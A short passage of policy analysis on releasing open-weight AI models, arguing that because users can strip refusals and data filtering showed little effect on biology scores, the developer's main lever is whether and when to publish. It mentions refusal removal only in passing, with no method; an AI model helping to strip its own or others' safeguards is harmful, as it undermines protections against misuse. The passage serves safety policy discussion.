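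The developer of an open-weight model can't tighten safeguards step by step, because users can remove refusals and don't need an account through which the developer could verify them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might still help after the weights are downloaded, but Wallace and colleagues found that roughly halving some of the biological data had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. The developer therefore mostly has to decide whether and when to publish. It has to weigh the benefits of openness against all the harm the weights could add for as long as they remain useful to attackers, including harm from retrained versions that it never tested.
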